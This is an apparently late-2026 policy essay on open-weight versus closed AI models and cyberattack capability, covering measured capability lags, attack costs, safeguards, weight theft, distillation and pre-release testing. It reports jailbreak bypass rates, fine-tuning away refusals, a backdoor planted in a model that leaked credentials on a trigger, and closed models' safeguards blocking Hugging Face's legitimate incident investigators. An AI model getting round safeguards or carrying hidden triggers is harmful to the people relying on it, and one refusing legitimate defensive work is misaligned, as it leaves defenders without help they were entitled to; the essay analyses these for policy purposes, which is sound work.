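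Defenders' numbers and computing power matter less than they seem to, because defenders have to protect every system while an attacker can pick the weakest. A bank's processors also do nothing to protect a rural hospital. Even if skilled teams gain little from AI because they are already good at breaking in, unskilled attackers may gain a great deal, and a restriction is partly meant to keep those attackers from becoming capable.

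Saxe's list of what needs fixing also gives reason to doubt that defenders will act quickly. It includes administration pages open to the whole internet, accounts without a second login step, outdated software with known flaws and employees who have more access than they need. These are old problems that could have been fixed without a frontier model. Kapoor and Narayanan, who expect AI to change the economy slowly because organisations adopt technology slowly, concede that attackers can skip this process. A hospital has to buy, approve and learn a tool that a criminal can start using right away. AI could make repairs cheaper, which would help where labour is short, but it would help less where a hospital can't switch off an old machine because patients depend on it.

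Saxe points out that AI tools for deceiving people have been around for a few years without revolutionising crime, and that reports from the large AI companies and Britain's cyber security agency mostly describe improvements to existing tactics. But he wrote on 1 July 2026, before GLM-5.3 was available, so his evidence is of little use for judging a world in which anyone can run a model that builds browser exploits. In October the security firm CrowdStrike reported that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*). So attackers are adopting open models, but it's unclear how much damage the models added, since some of the attacks might have happened anyway.

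Saxe also thinks that stopping the spread would take more cooperation than the United States and China have achieved on Taiwan, Iran or climate change. But Ding and Anderson report that by November, Tencent and Moonshot AI had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of new models before release, Alibaba had withheld the weights of its latest flagship, and the Chinese government had proposed an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure. A state may thus limit its own companies for its own reasons, without a treaty. It is unclear whether such limits will last, and they do not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

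### The open-weights letter and Amodei's reply

On 24 July 2026 a coalition led by Nvidia and Microsoft published a letter asking American policymakers to promote open-weight models (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) says the debut of Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and some officials were reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese models. PPC Land reported 77 signatories. By 3 August there were more than 270, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which includes the letter's text.

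Most of the letter is about lower prices, more competition and less dependence on one supplier. On security, the signatories argue that because attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability. They add that many outside teams can examine an open model and help fix its weaknesses, whereas relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. Many signatories sell the chips, cloud computing or hosting needed to run open models.

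The Microsoft text concedes that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because users can bypass them.

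The letter understates how much it matters that nobody can recall published weights. As long as nobody knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more, this is a reason to start with closed access, which a company can still widen or tighten later. The strength of that reason depends on the competition. If a rival is going to publish an equivalent model in three months anyway, starting with closed access preserves the choice for only three months.

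Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a post on the company's website that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control. He said that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not prevent attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

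Amodei disagrees about who gains from broad access, and thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where he fears that a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. Kapoor and Narayanan's precedent of fuzzers gives little reassurance about a threat of this kind.

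He wants to settle the matter with tests. Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to be tested for dangerous abilities before release. This is less neutral than it sounds, because a mandatory test has little point unless some models fail it. An open-weight model that failed would presumably have to stay unpublished or lose some of its abilities, which many signatories would call a restriction. Tests also reveal more about what a model can do than about who will benefit. They can show that a model builds exploits, but not whether hospitals will install the patches before criminals attack, since that depends on the hospitals.

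### The investigation at Hugging Face

Eight days before the letter, Hugging Face had described a case in which defenders could not use the best models. The OpenAI models that attacked the company in July left more than 17,000 recorded events in about four days. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's team first tried to analyse these events with leading closed models, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

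Hugging Face's team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own machines. The work took hours when it would usually take days, and the attack data never left the company. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already reconstructing the attack with open-source models when OpenAI's staff contacted the company.

People quickly drew broader conclusions from the episode. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, wrote that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models do without trouble. Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". Both remarks appear in Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), which also notes that Delangue's business is built around open models. Hugging Face's own disclosure is more modest.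 It says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on closed models, and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a later post-mortem, gives similar advice on the SANS Institute's website, and doesn't think a procedure for requesting exceptions is an adequate fallback.

The incident is good evidence that safeguards can delay a defender in an emergency, but weaker evidence for publishing the most capable models. GLM-5.2 was good enough for the investigation, even though the attacking models included an unreleased prototype that OpenAI considered more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. A less restricted account, arranged in advance, might also have been enough, though using it would have sent the attack data outside the company.

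Hugging Face is also an unusual victim, because it has AI engineers and its own hardware. A reader commenting on the disclosure asked whether a smaller organisation without such hardware could do the same. Even with the hardware, it would have a lot of work to do. Microsoft and Nvidia, which led the open-weights letter, warn in a joint paper that organisations running open models may have to supply the safeguards that a provider would otherwise handle, according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026). These organisations should also check that nobody has tampered with the model file. Researchers at the security firm ProjectDiscovery showed why by using a public dataset and one rented processor to hide a backdoor in a model from Alibaba. When the trigger appeared, the altered model leaked a project's credentials.

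A school with one part-time technician will not do any of this. It may still benefit indirectly if the maker of its software uses a good model to find a flaw and the fix installs automatically. In that case the software maker needs the access, not the school, and trusted access could in principle provide it.

### The factual questions behind the dispute

Better evidence could move people on several of these points:

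- **How soon does an open-weight model match a restricted one?** The answer may be three months for one capability and two years for another.
- **Whom does a restriction actually block?** Saxe assumes that few serious attackers depend on closed models and that many defenders do. Hugging Face is one blocked defender. Counts of refused security work, and of attackers whom developers have caught and cut off, would say more.
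- **How fast do ordinary organisations turn access into repairs?** Wide access needs them to be quick, or needs their suppliers to do the work for them. If hospitals with a good model fix their systems no faster than hospitals without one, the money should go to staff.
- **Does the answer differ between software and biology?** Someone could consistently favour wide access for bug-finding and strict limits on help with pathogens.
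- **Will governments pay for defences before a catastrophe seems close?** Resilience first depends on this as much as interim measures do.

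## How long the adaptation window is

The easiest part of the window to measure is the open-weight lag, the time between the release of a leading closed model and that of an open-weight model of similar measured ability. Testers give the same tasks to both kinds of model, look for the earlier closed model whose score the new open model matches, and count the months between the two releases:

L = (release date of the open model) − (release date of the closed model with about the same score)

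Open models with similar lags behind closed models can differ greatly in ability. In an invented example, the best closed model scores 25 in March and a new one scores 60 in April. An open model that scores 59 in August roughly matches the April model, so its lag is four months. An open model that scores 26 in August roughly matches the March model, so its lag is five months. The lags differ by only a month, but the first open model is far more useful to a criminal.

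### The AI Security Institute's study

In July 2026, AISI used this method in two settings. One was a set of 70 short tasks covering finding and exploiting flaws, cryptography and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen tasks suited a technical person with little security experience, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes, so a token limit works much like a time limit.

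GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. V4-Pro, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. The matches stayed the same when AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks.

The other setting was a set of simulated networks that a model had to attack from start to finish. The main one, The Last Ones, is the corporate network that Kimi K3 broke into once in ten attempts. The attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not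 among the strongest closed models at hacking.

The headline lag of four to seven months applies to GLM-5.2, not to open models in general. That seems the right measure of the window, since an attacker can download whichever open model is best. In earlier internal tests, AISI found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag may well have shrunk, but the two ranges overlap and the newer one is based on only two models.

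AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. They caution against applying the result to other capabilities, such as biology, or assuming that open models would repeat the April 2026 jump on the same schedule.

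### Why measurements differ

A model's lag can depend on which ability is measured. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models, examined GLM-5.2 in the same month. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which is a lag of four months. Its overall ability was similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, which is a lag of six months.

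The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. On a set of competition problems for high school students, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview 99.5, so hardly any lag can show up there. On a private test in which models rewrite programs in another language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 and Mythos Preview 80. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that the model could not have memorised.

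Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, compared models with ten security professionals on 291 hacking tasks and estimated that open models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It also estimated that the length of task the best models complete half the time, measured by the time a human expert needs, has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If the lag is L months and the doubling time is d months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as the best open one can. With both at 5.7 months, that is twice as long.

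But the same study found that GPT-5.3-Codex went from 3.1-hour tasks to 10.5-hour tasks when it had ten million tokens instead of two million. At the estimated pace of progress, a gain of that size would take about ten months. An attacker who can pay for five times as many tokens might therefore make up for using an older model. This won't always work, because some models stop making progress with plenty of tokens left, as GLM-5.2 did at step 11.

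The late-July joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 looks like evidence of a much longer lag. It used ExploitBench, the same test of Chrome flaws that Anthropic later gave GLM-5.3. NIST gives Kimi K3 a score of 32 percent and GLM-5.2 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 could score 32 percent without completing an exploit because the test gives credit for intermediate steps, such as making the browser crash. In The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29.

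The wide gap in July doesn't contradict a lag of four to seven months, because these gaps compare Kimi K3 with the best models of the day, whereas a lag compares it with older ones. Mythos Preview was only three and a half months old at the time, so even with the shortest lag AISI had measured, no open model would be expected to match it yet. The assessment was also preliminary. NIST explains that Kimi K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the two institutes could run, and that the estimate of its overall hacking ability came from ExploitBench alone.

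Kimi K3 did better on general tests than at hacking. The Decoder suggests this may be partly because Moonshot trained it on the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. An American official has accused Moonshot of such copying, but nobody has shown that it explains the scores.

Estimates also differ for GLM-5.3, the strongest open model at hacking when it was released. American government testers put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. The lag is six to seven months on an index of hacking ability from the research organisation Epoch AI, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

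| Source | Open model | What the testers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Almost 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attacks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking ability | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | 6 months |
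| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Open models in general | 291 hacking tasks | 5.7 months |
| The Straits Times, on government tests | GLM-5.3 | Hacking ability | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI's hacking index | 6 to 7 months |

### Did open models match the jump of April 2026?

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both date from April 2026. If the lag is four to seven months, open equivalents should have appeared between August and November. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. Axios reported that the company held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Z.ai released them at the end of the month, a little under five months after Mythos Preview.

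GLM-5.3 seems to be equivalent to Mythos Preview at building exploits. In Anthropic's test on Chrome flaws, it trailed Mythos Preview by only 1.5 percentage points, a difference that chance could easily produce. Kumari describes another Anthropic test, in which GLM-5.3 took full control of a program in 4 percent of 100 tasks. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 never did, so GLM-5.3 had at least passed Opus 4.6, a leading closed model from February.

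The government and Epoch estimates lead to different answers, however. The government's estimate of four months goes back from August to April, which would put GLM-5.3 level with the models that made the jump. Epoch's estimate of six to seven months goes back to January or February, before the jump. So on Epoch's index, no open model had matched Mythos Preview by the end of August.

The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3's abilities are uneven. Z.ai had trained it specifically on hacking tasks, and it may have gained more at building exploits than at running long attacks. The security firm Irregular gave it 13 scenarios that required planning an attack through several stages, and it completed three of them at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but the firm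 had seen closed models begin the same progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a similar test, according to The Straits Times. GLM-5.3's failure in Hacktron's PHP test also suggests that its abilities are uneven.

Memory may inflate some of GLM-5.3's other scores. In one test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked the model to find them. When Irregular reviewed the successful runs, it found that code the model remembered from training had contributed to about 80 percent of them. Closed models also use remembered code, so it's hard to know whether memory makes the lag look shorter or longer.

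A later test avoided this problem by using new web applications. The Israeli firm A Security built them with 14 flaws in each and had seven models look for the flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 percent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test doesn't compare either open model with Mythos Preview. The results do suggest that models can do well at finding flaws without having memorized them.

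The evaluation company Vals compared a DeepSeek model with GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that the OpenAI model achieved about 81 percent of the objectives in two simulated attacks and the DeepSeek model 73 percent. The DeepSeek model, which is open, again lagged further behind on the longer and harder attack, which went through one company's network to reach another's. It achieved 21 of the 31 objectives in that attack, and the OpenAI model achieved 27.

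For complete network attacks, the length of the window depends on how reliable a later model must be to count as equivalent to the first. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), and Kimi K3 did so about three months later. But Kimi K3 succeeded in only one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate from under 1 percent to over 40 percent. If the rate is 10 percent and attempts are independent, an attacker needs 22 attempts for a 90 percent chance of getting in. At 65 percent, about the rate the best closed models achieved, three attempts are enough. Each failed attempt against a real company also gives its defenders a chance to notice the attack.

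By December 2026, open models had matched the April jump in building browser exploits, which was near the early end of the predicted range for when they would. They had probably also matched it in finding flaws. There is no good evidence that they had matched it in long attacks, and some evidence that they had not.

### The falling price of a fixed capability

The cost of training a model to a given level of capability affects how soon another developer can produce an equivalent one. IFP's estimate that training efficiency improves at least tenfold a year applies to this cost. Once a model is available, the cost of running it affects how many attacks someone can afford.

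AISI compared the price of using pairs of models on tasks that both models solved every time. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task. Four months later, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, about a 2.5-fold drop. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and five months later DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, about a 45-fold drop. If these rates continued for a year, the price would fall 15-fold in the first case and about 9,000-fold in the second, so neither pair is a sound basis for inferring a trend. The figures come from advertised prices, which include whatever profit each company chooses to take, and cover only tasks that were easy for the weaker model.

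The Zero Energy test gives a cleaner comparison, because both models came from OpenAI and had the same objective. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into it in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that this typically cost $429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, while with GPT-6.2 Astra it cost $168, about 60 percent less, and took 15.4 hours.

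Some attacks are already so cheap that a lower price would hardly matter to someone who wants to carry out just one. Kumari describes a test in which Anthropic's researchers gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of GLM-5.3, public information about two flaws, one of them in Chrome. The model combined the flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, using eight hours of computing and 20 minutes of human attention.

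Price matters more to someone who wants to attack many targets. In the Vals test, an attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, according to Mediafax. At those prices, $1,000 would buy at least 333 attempts with DeepSeek's model and at most 58 with OpenAI's. Defenders can test their own systems just as cheaply.

Open models aren't always cheaper than closed ones. In A Security's test, each confirmed flaw cost $0.81 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash but $10.49 with GLM-5.3, slightly more than with the cheapest closed model. As Infosecurity Magazine points out, these figures exclude the cost of part of the work, so a full scan would cost more.

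### Why the window is not the same as the lag

The adaptation window starts with a clear forecast, which may come well before the closed model's release. Let F be the time between the two:

W = F + L

F could be long for help with known pathogens, since Toner considered that forecast clear in 2025. F was probably short for building exploits. If that forecast became clear only with Anthropic's warning on 7 April, the day it announced Mythos Preview, F was zero and the whole window lasted less than five months.

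The trend before the April jump gave good reason to expect trouble, but not a date that a hospital could plan around. In February 2026, the best closed models could complete 3.1-hour hacking tasks half the time with two million tokens. Extending Lyptus Research's trend from that figure would put models at 20-hour tasks, the length of The Last Ones, in about May 2027. Starting from the 10.5-hour figure for ten million tokens would move that date to July 2026. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April. The comparison is rough, because AISI allowed 100 million tokens and a single success is easier than succeeding half the time.

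The public can also learn of a capability late. AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December 2026, but OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September. With a lag of four to seven months, open equivalents would arrive between January and April 2027. A defender who learned of the capability from the December report would have one to four months left to adapt.

That forecast may be too pessimistic. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network for intruders, and some Windows protections were off. Help Net Security reports that a network set-up mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Open developers may also need longer to match a jump of this size.

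The window can end sooner than the usual lag would suggest. Theft of a closed model's weights could end it overnight, and so could a second developer's decision to publish the weights of a similar model. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, and if OpenAI had published GPT-5.5's weights, the window might have lasted only weeks.

Somebody can also improve a model that is already public. GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026), and Z.ai announced it two months after releasing GLM-5.2. Part of the additional training was practice on hacking tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from June, so a well-equipped group could have tried similar training in private. It would have needed a lot of computing power and expertise, and there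 is no sign that anyone succeeded. Still, the capability could have reached people outside the leading companies before the release of GLM-5.3 in August, which is the latest possible date.

Attackers also need time, A, to put a new model to use, which gives defenders extra days or months. Serious harm then starts around W + A, and the shortfall is D − W − A, where D is the time the defences take. A model as large as GLM-5.3, with about 700 billion parameters, needs expensive hardware, though an attacker can rent the hardware. Kimi K3's attack on The Last Ones started from inside the network, so a criminal would first have had to find a way in.

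Nobody seems to have a good estimate of A. It could be very short for experts, since Anthropic's test took 20 minutes of human attention, but the experts in that test already knew which flaws to use and how to direct the model. Novices would need longer, but it would be safer to plan as though A were zero for a skilled criminal group or a state.

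## Which controls delay the spread of a capability

Someone who wants a dangerous capability can misuse an account with a closed model's developer, steal the model's weights, train a similar model or wait until somebody publishes one. Most controls block only one of these routes. If t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the dates on which different routes would give a particular attacker the capability, the attacker gets it on the earliest date that remains:

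T = min(t₁, t₂, t₃, …)

A control delays an attacker only if it blocks the attacker's fastest route, and then only until the next one opens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal group could misuse a closed model in month 1 or download an equivalent in month 6. Perfect safeguards on the closed model would delay the group by five months. If those safeguards fail, a ban on publishing the equivalent would not delay the group at all.

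### Safeguards on closed models

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, describes the layers of protection its members use. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests. Classifiers, often smaller models, check requests and answers, and can block a harmful answer when the main model fails to refuse. Developers also monitor how customers use their accounts, and can verify customers' identities and give some customers more access than others. These layers depend on one another. For example, banning an account achieves little if its owner can open another under a false name.

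Refusals make a large difference to what a casual user can get. The nonprofit SaferAI gave models offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, while Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* cites an earlier CAISI test that combined openly malicious requests with common methods of bypassing safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of the requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

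Eight percent is still a lot if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of success, an attacker would have a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in nine attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, but this calculation illustrates why developers need monitoring and bans as well as refusals. The Next Web reports that another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of widely applicable bypasses in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

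None of these tests measures delay. Safeguards probably delay novices most, because a novice needs a lot of help and may not recognise a wrong answer. A skilled group can fill some gaps itself or use an open model. For hacking, the delay can last only until a comparable open model appears, which took four to seven months in AISI's tests.

The controls that create this delay also block legitimate users, as when closed models blocked requests from Hugging Face's investigators in July 2026. Even an accurate classifier can block many more honest people than attackers, because attackers are rare. In a hypothetical example, 100 of a million users are attackers, and a classifier flags 95 of them but also one in every thousand honest users. It will flag about 1,000 honest users, so more than nine in ten of the people it flags are honest. Identity checks can reduce these mistaken blocks by letting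 vetted defenders through, but they add paperwork and require users to give up some privacy.

### Stolen weights

A thief who copied a closed model's weights would have the whole model at once and could remove its refusals. The company would not see how the thief used it. The thief would still need hardware to run the model. A state that stole the weights might keep them to itself, and criminals would then have to wait as before. If the thief published the weights, the window would end for everyone.

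Companies limit the risk of model weights being stolen by restricting which employees and machines can reach them and by watching for unusual transfers. By 2024 companies were already investing vast resources in preventing theft, according to *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. These measures place an unusually small burden on legitimate users, who hardly notice them. They burden the company's own researchers more, since researchers may have to wait for permission to work with a model.

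The delay that weight security adds is hard to estimate. A year without a known theft may mean that the defences worked, that nobody capable tried, or that the company never noticed a theft. Security can delay the spread of a capability only until an equivalent becomes available some other way. That delay could be longer than the open-weight lag, which is counted from a model's release, because a thief can take the model months earlier.

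Weight security also works only until the first successful theft, because a company can't disable a stolen model the way it can change a stolen password. Early theft could be worse for defenders than early publication, because they might not know that an attacker already had the capability.

### Copying a model through its outputs

A developer can distill a closed model without breaking into any systems, by sending it many prompts, collecting the answers and training its own model on them. Distillation is common and often legitimate, since companies use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about rivals who do it against the terms of service, often through accounts that hide who they are.

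Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported such campaigns by Chinese companies. Anthropic's report, the most detailed, attributed more than 16 million interactions to DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, through more than 24,000 accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 interactions per account, which one busy programmer could plausibly reach. A limit on each account would have missed much of the activity.

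That spring, the White House issued a memorandum on distillation, both houses of Congress worked on legislation, and the three companies set up a way to coordinate their defences, according to Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026), which is critical of the American response. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies in Anthropic's report. The agencies claimed that the six had extracted billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of their development strategy.

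China's commerce ministry denied the allegations and said that American companies had "extensively distilled Chinese models", according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. The advisory says GPT-5 was among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in early 2025 and OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August. The data may have gone into later versions of DeepSeek's models, but the mismatch is a reason to treat the advisory's list with some caution.

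The agencies recommend that companies look for suspicious patterns across many accounts and share what they find. Signs include round-the-clock use without normal human pauses and new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Companies can then make the answers less useful for training, for instance by reducing the depth of reasoning or quietly switching the customer to a weaker model.

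Secretly giving suspected distillers a weaker model is risky for honest customers. A security company that scans code all night may look much like a distiller. If the developer bans it, the company can complain or switch to another model, but if it is secretly given a weaker model, it may conclude that its code is safe when the better model would have found a flaw. Temporary controls are meant to help such companies, so it would be safer to reserve secret changes for confirmed cases of distillation.

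Companies that distil also get around the checks by buying access through intermediaries known as "transfer stations", which hide where requests come from, and by switching to another provider when one blocks them. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) argues that industry defences alone can't solve the coordination problem or impose serious enough consequences on the companies responsible. Blocking distillation also can't undo earlier copying. CNAS (2026) warns that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil.

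### How much of the lag distillation explains

The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group, argues in *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* that distillation explains why the best Chinese models have stayed a few months behind the American ones since early 2025. It thinks a repeated cycle of copying and release explains such a steady gap better than independent innovation does.

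A steady gap is weak evidence for this. If Chinese developers had a fixed fraction of American computing power and became more efficient at the same rate, the simple formula log R / log g from earlier would give a constant lag even without copying. The gap also hasn't been especially steady over the longer term. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14.

Kyle Chan, in written testimony for a House committee, accepts that the distillation campaigns are serious but denies that they fully explain Chinese progress. He argues that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in papers from Chinese laboratories. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* gives technical reasons for doubt. Training on another model's answers doesn't always improve a model, and distillation may not help with reinforcement learning,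 in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Distillation at scale also takes a lot of computing power.

Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate the causes. The agencies claim that Moonshot used significant data from Anthropic's Fable 5 to train the model. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, withdrew it three days later after an American export order, and restored it on 1 July. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. By then, Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks, which is presumably enough time to improve a nearly finished model but not to build one of that size from scratch. The White House also says that Moonshot used banned American chips in Thailand, as Chris McGuire explains in a Council on Foreign Relations discussion. Whatever Moonshot copied, Kimi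 K3 was still about six months behind American models at hacking.

Distillation may matter less for the most dangerous skills, because the answers available to copy have already passed through the closed model's safeguards. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits after practice on hacking tasks, even though the public could not query Mythos Preview. The agencies say that Z.ai had distilled GPT-5.5, which was also strong at hacking, so copying may have contributed, but practice seems the more likely source of this skill.

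The Institute for Progress estimates that blocking distillation might add about seven months to the American lead. That therefore looks like the high end of what to expect, at least for hacking. A successful crackdown would provide better evidence. If American companies blocked most distillation for a year and the gap didn't widen, copying had probably explained little of the earlier pace.

### Testing before anyone publishes the weights

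Nobody can recall published weights, so a test for dangerous abilities has to come before release. Such a test is useful even though users can remove an open model's safeguards, as long as it measures what the model can do without them.

In August 2025, OpenAI tried the second kind of test on gpt-oss, its first set of large open-weight models in years. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) asked how dangerous a capable attacker could make the larger of the two models. They played the part of an attacker who had expertise in training and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

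The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, while performance on general benchmarks held up. They then trained it further in two dangerous fields, using specialist data and practice with a web browser for biology, and security competition problems for hacking. This let them estimate the most the model could do, which a test of the released version would have missed.

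Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" risk level in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others. On four outside tests, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the open model DeepSeek R1. It was also worse than o3 at hacking. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available in open models, and the result contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

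OpenAI was judging its own product, and it didn't retrain the competing open models in the same way. Not retraining them probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, so this doesn't undermine the decision to publish. The comparison with existing open models is a deeper problem, because if each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release can pass while the total danger keeps growing. A fixed-capability target avoids this because it depends on whether a model gives a novice meaningful help, regardless of what others have published.

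A worst-case test can also become outdated. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2's base model, and to predict the result, a tester would have had to match training that Z.ai had not yet done. Testers need to leave a margin for methods that somebody may invent after release.

Testing of this quality costs a company like OpenAI little compared with training, but it could be too expensive for a university or a small firm. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics including David Sacks worry about regulatory capture, in which the largest companies support safety rules that keep smaller competitors out. A rule could reduce testing costs by requiring the full test only for models that do well on cheap initial tests, or by having a public institute run it.

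*Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends different degrees of openness depending on a model's assessed risk and demonstrated safety. So far, governments have focused more on closed models. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of hacking risks doesn't cover open models. An essay in Tech Policy Press argues that the reasons for government supervision of closed models also apply to open ones.

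### Waiting, and leaving things out

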